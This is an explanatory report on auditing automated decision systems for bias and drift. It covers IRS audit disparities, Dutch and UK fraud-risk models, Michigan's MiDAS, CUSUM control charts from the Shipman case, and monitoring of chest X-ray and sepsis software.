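Elzayn and colleagues released their first results in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may make up a larger share of audits than of the population. He added that the IRS used imputed race only to study past audits and would never use it to select people for audit.

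In September, the IRS (2023) reported that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised to cut postal audits of the EITC and similar credits substantially, change how its risk score used information about where children live, test two alternative selection methods, and publish the test results. Werfel (2023), in *Prepared Remarks*, said that the IRS had developed the new risk score between 2020 and 2022, so it was not simply a response to the study.

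GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's watchdog, identifies a further problem in how the IRS judged its selections. The agency tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no additional revenue. If a taxpayer never answers the audit letter, the IRS refuses the claim and counts the audit as a success. The agency's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it may be selecting people who do not answer letters instead of people who broke the rules. GAO recommended calculating the rate without these cases. The IRS agreed, but in updates from January 2025 GAO still listed this and its five other recommendations as open.

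The IRS division that handles most EITC audits opened 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

Cutting audits reduces the harm but doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut audit rates for all claimants by 53% from their 2014 levels, the rate for Black claimants would have fallen from 3.00% to 1.41% and the rate for others from 1.04% to 0.49%. The gap would have more than halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited.

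No published measurement appears to show whether the new risk score changed that ratio. In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had done a preliminary analysis by race but considered it premature to share findings before most of the audits had closed. The agency had set no target for reducing the disparity. Officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, but TIGTA found it unclear how they would measure noncompliance by race. One way would be to combine a random sample with imputed race. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audit selections every year.

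Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration put the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave within days of the January 2025 inauguration, and that the president's order ending federal diversity programmes had "likely stalled" efforts to fix racial bias in tax audits. The hub's director, Diane Lim, said that removing the team could hurt further research into racial disparities in tax enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Equity Hub Caught in Trump’s DEI Crosshairs (Podcast)* (2025).

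The audit programme has also changed so much that a new measurement would be hard to interpret. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. A smaller racial gap might reflect staff cuts rather than better selection. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that the remaining audits still fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers.

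Pressure to audit credit claimants may grow again. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes how earlier attention to improper payments led Congress and government watchdogs to push the IRS to audit more EITC claimants.

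## Fraud checks on students and benefit claimants

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to check for grant fraud. Students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and some claimed it while living at home. The score did not use ethnicity, and the agency had no record of it for individual students. The US tax researchers had dealt with a similar gap by imputing race from names and neighbourhoods. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, instead used an algorithm to search for groups that DUO labelled high-risk unusually often, without specifying the groups in advance. They had the scores of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019.

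DUO calculated the score with a simple formula:

Risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those in the lowest levels of vocational training. Students got more points if they were young and lived close to their parents. The adjustment of 0 to 30 points depended on a student's age in different official records and on how long the student had lived away. A score of 60 or more meant high risk, and staff used the risk categories to choose whom to investigate.

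A 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents got 65 points for distance and age. With no adjustment, the final score was 78 for a student in the lowest levels of vocational training and 52 for one at university, so only the vocational student counted as high-risk.

European law makes it hard to test such a score for ethnic bias. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or gender. The AI Act adds a possible exception where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain how the two laws fit together.

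### Searching for affected groups without demographic data

The researchers adapted a method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster where the high-risk label varies most. For a yes-or-no label, this is the cluster whose share of high-risk students is closest to half.
3. Split that cluster in two by grouping students with similar education, age and distance from their parents.
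4. Keep the split if both parts contain at least a minimum number of students.
5. Repeat with clusters the algorithm has not yet tried to split, until none remain.

For the 2014 data, the researchers tried minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students and kept the one that separated the clusters best. The method therefore could not isolate an affected group of, say, 2,000 students.

An algorithm that searches for differences will find some even in random data. To guard against this, the researchers used 80% of the students to form the clusters and kept the other 20% for testing. They assigned each test student to the cluster with the most similar typical characteristics, then compared each cluster's high-risk rate with that of everyone else. Because they tested several clusters, they also applied the Bonferroni correction. In simulations with no real differences, these precautions together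 prevented false findings.

The algorithm found three clusters among the 214,599 students from 2014 who had a usable score:

| Cluster | Students | High-risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

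In the test set, 49% of students in the last cluster were high-risk, against 14% of all other students, a difference far larger than chance could explain. The 2019 data formed two clusters, in which 46% and 17% of students were high-risk.

The last column comes from the national statistics office, which counted how many students had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent were born outside Europe, for each combination of education, age and distance. Holstege and colleagues used these counts to estimate the share of such students in each cluster, but not to form the clusters.

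The counts are stronger evidence of ethnic disparity than the clusters. The algorithm grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO used in its score, so the clusters largely reproduced a rule that anyone with the scoring table could have read. Clustering would be more useful for a model too complex to read this way. The counts showed whom the rule affected. If students in the same cluster were equally likely to be labelled high-risk whatever their background, the table implies that about 28% of students with a non-European background were high-risk, compared with 18% of others.

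The Dutch education minister apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The government announced €61 million in compensation. DUO had scored more than 350,000 students by then.

### The hit-rate test

DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the data, so Holstege and colleagues did not use outcomes and could not tell whether the affected group also broke the rules more often. When an agency has more outcomes, an auditor can compare hit rates, the share of flagged people in each group who turn out to have broken the rules. A lower hit rate in one group suggests that the agency flags people in that group on weaker evidence.

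The test can mislead when risk is spread differently within the groups. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office flags every claim with at least a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of the claimant's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk claims | 800 with a 5% chance | 800 with a 10% chance |
| Medium-risk claims | 100 with a 25% chance | 200 with a 25% chance |
| High-risk claims | 100 with a 65% chance | None |
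| Wrong claims in total | 130 of 1,000 | 130 of 1,000 |
| Wrong claims among those flagged | 90 of 200 (45%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The office applies the same threshold to both groups, but the hit-rate test suggests bias against group B. Group A's hit rate is higher only because some of the group's claims are far above the threshold.

The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the office starts flagging 200 of group A's low-risk claims as well, but none of group B's, even though group B's low-risk claims are twice as likely to be wrong. Group A's hit rate falls to 100 of 400, or 25%, which is the same as group B's, so the test finds no problem.

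An auditor can avoid both mistakes by comparing only claims just above the threshold, where the hit rate in the original example is 25% for both groups. This requires recorded scores and many such claims. By the formula used for earlier cases, distinguishing a hit rate of 25% from one of 20% takes about 1,090 of them per group.

### How past investigations bias later ones

Agencies often train fraud models on the results of past investigations, so the models can repeat any bias in whom investigators chose to check. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants and 50 wrong claims. Investigators check 400 random people from group A but only 100 from group B, and find 20 wrong claims in group A and 5 in group B. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will learn that group A is four times as risky.

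If the office divides its next 500 checks in that proportion, it will again find 20 wrong claims in group A and 5 in group B, and the new data will seem to confirm the model. If it spends all 500 checks on group A, it will find about 25 wrong claims there and none in group B.

Counting wrong claims per check rather than per claimant solves the problem in this example, because the rate is then 5% in both groups. It does not help if investigators judge one group more harshly. An investigator who rejects group A's claims on weaker evidence raises that group's recorded rate of wrong claims, which makes the extra checks look justified. To detect this, the agency needs random checks and reviewers who don't know why they received a case.

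### The UK model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people waiting for their first regular payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Since 2021–22 it has used a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. The DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The feedback problem could therefore arise here. A member of staff reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

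In February 2024, DWP analysed the model by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It found statistically significant disparities for all four, in whom the model flagged and in what staff then decided, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department saw no immediate concern of unfair treatment, saying it had reviewed the disparities and that a human always makes the decision. It had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but argued that the same safeguards protected everyone.

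The Public Law Project, a charity that obtained the analysis, accused DWP of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. Computer Weekly noted that the analysis did not mention automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a computer suggests. The published version also hid which age groups and nationalities were affected.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives figures for requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. In the table, a referral rate of 2 means that the model flagged a group twice as often as the comparison group. The hit rate is based on the flagged requests that staff refused.

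| Group | Compared with | Relative referral rate | Relative hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats it as a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. By that standard, the model worked well for the youngest group but not for people aged 45 to 65 or non-UK nationals. The department promised to retrain the model but still concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination.

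That standard ignores the size of the differences. Couples pass because both of their figures are below 1, but their hit rate was a quarter of single claimants'. That gap would usually be read as a sign that the model flagged couples on much weaker evidence. It could also arise because risk is spread differently in the two groups, so DWP would need to compare requests near the threshold.

Despite equal hit rates, an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often and was wrong about a similar share of those it flagged. In August 2026 a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK closed its inquiry after DWP assured it that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)).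 But the health-care and tax cases show that leaving out a characteristic does not prevent a disparity.

DWP's argument about human review is stronger than its critics suggest, though incomplete. Staff receive a mix of flagged requests and randomly chosen low-risk ones, and are not told the risk rating or that a model made the referral, which should reduce automation bias. Flagged requests that staff approve are typically delayed by only one day. But the department counts every refusal as a correct referral, so its analysis cannot show whether staff wrongly refuse some groups more often. An independent second review of a random sample of refusals could show this.

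The lack of data on most characteristics is harder to fix. DWP asks claimants optional equality questions, but fewer than 70% of those flagged gave usable answers, which is below the department's minimum for analysis. Age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic it tested in 2025. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International warned the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The Dutch audit suggests one way around this, since a statistics office could supply counts for groups of claimants without revealing anyone's ethnicity to the department.

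Trendall also reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP says the model finds fraud about three times as often as random selection. Both claims can be true, but the small saving makes the disparities harder to justify.

DWP sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026 (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). In October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). It may have been distinguishing such referrals from those of the advances model, which sends requests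 to staff who decide on payment.

By November, DWP was also testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. These reviews check whether people receive the right amount, so they can uncover underpayments as well as fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*). If DWP also reviews a random sample of claims during the test, it can measure error rates in each group it has data on, including among people the model would not select.

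### Michigan's MiDAS system

Some failures are so large that an audit can find them without demographic data or a large sample. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that detected supposed fraud and imposed penalties automatically. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. By August 2015, the agency had used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud, and it demanded repayments of up to four times the original benefits. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) reports that a later audit of over 22,000 accusations found that 93% were wrong.

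One cause was that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If they truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight weeks, MiDAS treated the difference as a sign of fraud. It then posted questions to the person's online account, which many people no longer used, and treated them as guilty if they did not answer within ten days.

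If 93% of accusations were wrong, a random sample of ten would have contained at least eight wrong ones 97% of the time. If only 10% had been wrong, fewer than one sample in two million would have contained that many. The audited cases may not have been typical, but even if every accusation outside the audit had been correct, about half of the 40,000 would still have been wrong, and a sample of ten would have included at least three wrong ones about 95% of the time.

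A few investigators could have checked ten accusations within days by calling the claimants and their employers, because the facts about each person's past earnings already existed. Instead, the agency let the system run for almost two years without a human considering the facts of any case.

Appeals did not make up for the missing sample. Most people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed. Judges who heard the remaining cases repeatedly criticised the system, and Gilman argues that by 2014 these cases were enough to alert the agency, which resisted. The agency stopped the automated decisions in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. More than a thousand of the people accused declared bankruptcy.

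The agency's own totals also showed warning signs. Suspected fraud rose fivefold in one year, and annual penalties grew from $3 million to $69 million.

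## Control charts: from the Shipman murders to chest X-ray software

Michigan's fraud figures rose so sharply that anyone reading the totals could have noticed. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed patients for more than 20 years while nobody was counting the deaths among his patients. According to The Shipman Inquiry, a court convicted him in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients, after an investigation that began 18 months earlier with a single death. The inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims.

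Most of Shipman's victims were older women, and each death could pass as natural. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest who died at home in January 1986, on a day when Shipman was due to visit. Sixteen years passed before anyone concluded that he must have killed her. Shipman often signed the death certificates himself, so the usual check on a suspicious death depended on his own account.

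The totals were far more revealing. In 2001, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected based on other local doctors. He found 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed a year later.

### When a chart would have raised an alarm

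In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a close relative of the CUSUM chart to the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. Their chart would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and on whose death rate they used for comparison. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come 13 years before his arrest, when about 150 of the confirmed victims were still alive. But Spiegelhalter and Best call this detection only theoretical, because death rates for individual doctors were not available at the time.

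A control chart is useful only if it doesn't flag too many innocent doctors. In *Following Shipman* (2003), Aylin, Best and colleagues ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Charts designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations in the death rate among a doctor's patients flagged 33 doctors, and charts designed to detect a rise of four flagged 12, with Shipman in both groups.

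The other alarms probably had innocent explanations. Spiegelhalter and Best report that many patients of the 11 other doctors in the smaller group had died in care homes. Aylin and colleagues also point to hospices and poor data. If the rest of England and Wales had resembled the study areas, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors would have flagged roughly 290 besides Shipman with the stricter design and 860 with the looser one. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend screening with the charts, then investigating cautiously in several stages.

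### The simple chart

The physicist Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s to separate the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation that has a particular cause. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with signatures. Five signatures by the same person all differ slightly, and it would be pointless to look for a separate cause of each difference. A sixth that looks quite different does need an explanation, which in this example is forgery.

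For a rate, the chart has a centre line at the expected value p and limits three standard errors away:

Limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of cases behind each point. If 5% of cases normally have a bad outcome and an office handles 100 cases a month, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the upper limit is 11.5%. A month with 12 or more bad outcomes therefore triggers an alarm. By chance alone, such a month occurs about once in 20 years.

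Mohammed and colleagues drew such a chart for women aged 65 and over in Shipman's area. The death rate among his patients was within the limits in 1992 and 1994 but outside them in 1993 and from 1995 to 1998. They advise against narrowing the limits to two standard errors, because a stable process would often cross them and staff would be blamed for chance variation.

The simple chart's weakness is that it tests each point separately. Suppose the odds of a bad outcome double, which raises the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Only about one month in four will have 12 or more bad outcomes, so the alarm takes four months to sound on average, or about 410 cases. A run of months at 9% or 10% is strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't trigger the alarm because no single month crosses the limit.

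*Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports figures from the Imperial College study. In the early 1990s, about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected, which was only 1.7 standard deviations above the average once the researchers allowed for ordinary differences between doctors. By 1998 the excess had reached nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations.

### The CUSUM

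A CUSUM keeps a running score of the evidence. After each case, the auditor adds a weight W to the previous score and replaces any negative result with zero:

S = max(0, previous S + W)

An alarm follows when S reaches a threshold. The weight compares two explanations of the latest outcome: that nothing has changed, and that the odds of a bad outcome are now R times as high. It is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is under the second explanation. If p is the expected risk in that case, then

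W after a bad outcome = log(R / (1 − p + Rp))

W after a good outcome = log(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With an expected risk of 5% and a test for doubled odds (R = 2), a bad outcome adds 0.644 to the score and a good one subtracts 0.049. If nothing has changed, the score loses about 0.014 per case on average and stays near zero. If the odds have doubled, 9.5% of outcomes are bad, and the score gains an average of 0.095 × 0.644 − 0.905 × 0.049, or about 0.017 per case. At that rate, it would take roughly 260 cases to reach a threshold of 4.5. The true average is nearer 215, because the score can't fall below zero, which limits its early losses.

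The floor at zero also keeps a long run of good results from offsetting later failures. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared charts with and without the floor in simulations where six patients in a row died after 93 ordinary operations. The CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while a chart of expected minus actual deaths, which has no floor, was over its limit in only 32% of them.

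Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Steiner and Woodall report that at 5% risk, a threshold of 2.9 gives about 1,300 cases between false alarms. The other figures below come from a standard approximation.

| Threshold | Average cases between false alarms | Average cases to detect doubled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1,300 | 125 |
| 4.5 | 7,400 | 215 |
| 6.0 | 35,000 | 300 |

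Raising the threshold from 2.9 to 6.0 makes false alarms about 27 times rarer but only slightly more than doubles the delay. A CUSUM with as few false alarms as the monthly chart above would need about 280 cases to detect the change, compared with the chart's 410. The auditor still has to decide how much harm a late alarm would do. If each bad outcome is a death, fewer false alarms may not justify waiting for 85 more cases.

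### Adjusting for risk

A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will have more deaths than a trainee who takes the easiest. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, accounted for this by giving each patient their own p, estimated before the operation. A death then adds 0.67 to the score if the patient's risk was 2.5%, but only 0.26 if it was about 54%. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the low-risk patient and 0.43 for the high-risk one.

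They tested the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. On the unadjusted charts, the trainees looked unusually good and one experienced surgeon looked unusually bad. Both alarms disappeared after adjustment. With a threshold of 4.5 and this centre's mix of patients, a false alarm would occur about once in 9,600 operations, or roughly every nine years.

The adjustment is only as accurate as the risk estimates. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who has some discretion in scoring patients' risk can inflate it, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than expected. Similarly, if the expected risk for an automated system's decisions comes from a model with the same bias, the biased results will look normal after adjustment.

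### Control charts in use across English hospitals

Since 2007, Imperial College has run CUSUM charts on deaths in England's acute hospitals, with separate charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures. An early alert helped trigger an investigation that found severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*.

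Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts up to October 2016, about 90 a year. The system's designers set each chart's threshold to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. There are 122 charts for each of about 150 hospital trusts, so up to 19 alerts a year, about a fifth of the total, could be false alarms.

The regulator pursued 154 of a sample of 204 alerts. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these cases and said failings might have affected patients in 25%. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the hospitals investigated themselves and the study did not include similar reviews at hospitals without an alert. Half the investigations also found problems with how staff had coded the records.

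The charts were also slower in practice than the theory suggests. The letter to the hospital went out a median of 15 weeks after a score crossed the threshold.

### Why daily testing produces false alarms

Many monitoring systems run an ordinary significance test every day instead of using control charts, and send an alert whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If each day's test uses new data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and a year of testing produces about 18 false alarms.

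Testing all the data collected so far is better but does not solve the problem. If an auditor tests the accumulating data at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

Some tests stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. In one kind, which works like a bet, the auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and, in the example with 5% risk, multiplies it by 1.905 after each bad outcome and by 0.952 after each good one. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Someone who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. An auditor who raises the alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, even when checking after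 every case.

The multipliers are the CUSUM weights before taking logarithms, so reaching £20 is the same as a CUSUM without its floor at zero reaching log 20, or about 3.0. The floor in effect tops the auditor's money back up to £1 whenever it falls below that. This helps the CUSUM quickly detect a change that starts late, but it also means a false alarm will eventually occur. The betting test is better for checking whether a system has been unfair since the audit began, while the CUSUM is better for detecting when a sound system has gone wrong.

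*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applies this approach to comparisons between groups. In a simplified version, the auditor pairs each applicant from the district where the lender refuses 12% with one from the district where it refuses 10%. The auditor multiplies the money by 1.1 if the lender refuses only the first applicant, by 0.9 if it refuses only the second, and otherwise leaves the money unchanged. The money would reach £20 after about 2,900 pairs on average, though some audits would take more than twice as long. The fixed test needed 3,840 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding the same gap, and its auditor could look at the results only once.

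The size of the bet matters because, with multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7, the money would tend to shrink even though the gap is real. Practical methods therefore adjust the bet as the data come in.

### False alarms in drift detectors

Drift detectors compare recent data with a reference set. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often five common detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. He simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing daily batches at random from the same set of about 30,000 census records, and repeated this five times.

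The worst performer was the population stability index, which sorts values into bins and measures how far each bin's share has moved. The usual threshold is 0.2. Its false alarms depended almost entirely on the size of the daily batch:

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Like the four-fifths rule, a fixed threshold ignores sampling error. With ten equal bins and no drift, the index averages about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 records that is 0.18, which is almost at the threshold. The detector also checks 14 variables each day, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

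The other detectors raised few false alarms with 200 records a day, but they differed in how well they detected changes in the data. When Singh added up to 20 years to people's ages, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples have the same distribution, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost nothing.

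Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but his detailed results are identical with and without it, so the experiment does not support that conclusion. The results for the stability index are more convincing, because the arithmetic implies that small batches will cause problems.

### Risk-adjusted charts on chest X-ray software

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues used the surgeons' method to monitor AI. They ran two commercial products for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays on 898 past images from one British hospital trust and 564 from another. Each trust kept its own images, and only summary results went to a central dashboard.

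Nobody knew the correct diagnosis for each image, so the charts monitored what the software reported instead of whether it was right. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, the researchers did the following:

1. Use an initial set of X-rays to estimate how likely the software is to report the finding, given the patient's age and sex.
2. Treat that probability as p, and a positive report as the "bad" outcome.
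3. Run one CUSUM for a doubling of the odds and another for a halving.
4. Simulate 5,000 runs without any change, and set each threshold so that about 5% of them raise a false alarm.

Most of the charts stayed within their limits. One product began reporting a type of lung opacity more often and two findings about the aorta less often. The other began reporting masses in the middle of the chest more often.

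These four signals are weak evidence of drift. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and 80 charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of four signals by chance. Neither company updated its software during the study, so any real change must have come from the X-rays, perhaps because the mix of patients changed in ways that age and sex did not capture.

The absence of a signal is not very reassuring for rare findings either. If the software normally reports a finding in 1% of X-rays, a chart with this false-alarm rate would need roughly 800 images after a change, nearly the whole sample, to detect that the odds of reporting it had doubled.

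The main limitation of these charts is that they can detect a change in the software's behaviour but not an error it has made from the start. The baseline comes from the software's own past reports, so if the software has always missed a certain kind of tumour, the chart will stay flat however much data is collected. Finding such an error requires checking the reports against patient outcomes or an independent reading of the X-rays.

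The charts also leave out more than a third of the study's images. The platform deleted raw records after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so the charts cover only the first trust. The researchers recommend deciding, before a system goes live, how long to keep monitoring data.

In a test of how readers responded to the software, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected its reports on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the software did not rise among the experienced radiographers at the first trust. Among the trainee radiologists at the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The trainees may have become less critical, or they may have learned when the software was right. The study had no correct diagnoses, so it cannot distinguish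 these explanations. If readers do become less critical, their agreement is no longer an independent check on the software.

### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

Some software goes further and issues the report on a normal X-ray by itself. This is attractive, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), because Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. UK rules currently prohibit autonomous reporting because a human must sign each report, but a product from the company Oxipit has received the first European CE mark for it.

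Hospitals normally check the quality of X-ray reports by comparing one reader's report with another's. If the software clears an X-ray and no radiologist looks at it, there is no second reading to compare. The hospital still learns about false alarms, because radiologists read everything the software flags, but it learns about missed disease only if a patient returns with symptoms or someone files a complaint. Nash and colleagues expect such returns and complaints to be too rare to rely on.

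One proposal is for radiologists to re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has cleared. This provides the missing comparison between the software's decisions and a radiologist's, as random audits do in tax enforcement. The size of the sample determines how long a fault can go undetected.

Suppose a hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day and 30% of them are abnormal. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software set up for autonomous use caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If the software caught 99% of abnormal X-rays and recognised 50% of normal ones, it would clear about 106 X-rays a day, and 0.85% of those would be abnormal. The hospital re-reads one in ten and runs a CUSUM with a threshold of 4.5.

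If the odds of a miss double, the chart needs about 1,150 re-readings, or three and a half months, to raise an alarm. In that time, about 95 more patients than usual would receive a normal report on an abnormal X-ray. Re-reading every cleared X-ray would cut the delay to 11 days but save the radiologists no work. A sensible compromise is to re-read a larger share during the first months and after every software update, when a new fault is most likely.

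The radiologists should not know which X-rays the software has cleared, or they may be inclined to agree with it. Mixing the sample into their ordinary work would prevent this, and Nash and colleagues note that regular exposure to normal X-rays also helps radiologists keep their judgement calibrated. The hospital also has to define "normal" before it starts counting. Studies differ on whether harmless long-term changes are normal, so a radiologist and the software could classify an X-ray differently even if both found the same changes.

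## Sepsis alerts: drift, late outcomes and predictions that change what happens

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Because early treatment saves lives, many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The researchers who put chest X-ray software on control charts had no diagnoses to check it against, but hospitals that use sepsis software eventually learn which patients fell ill. By then, the alerts may have changed what happened to those patients.

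### Outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital, as ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says* reports. The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

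The model's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" set-up with a low threshold, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses by reducing false alarms (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The low threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have missed at least as many cases. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. These were about 7% of the patients with sepsis, and to find them staff would have had to check about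 6,900 hospitalisations, or 38 for each of the 183.

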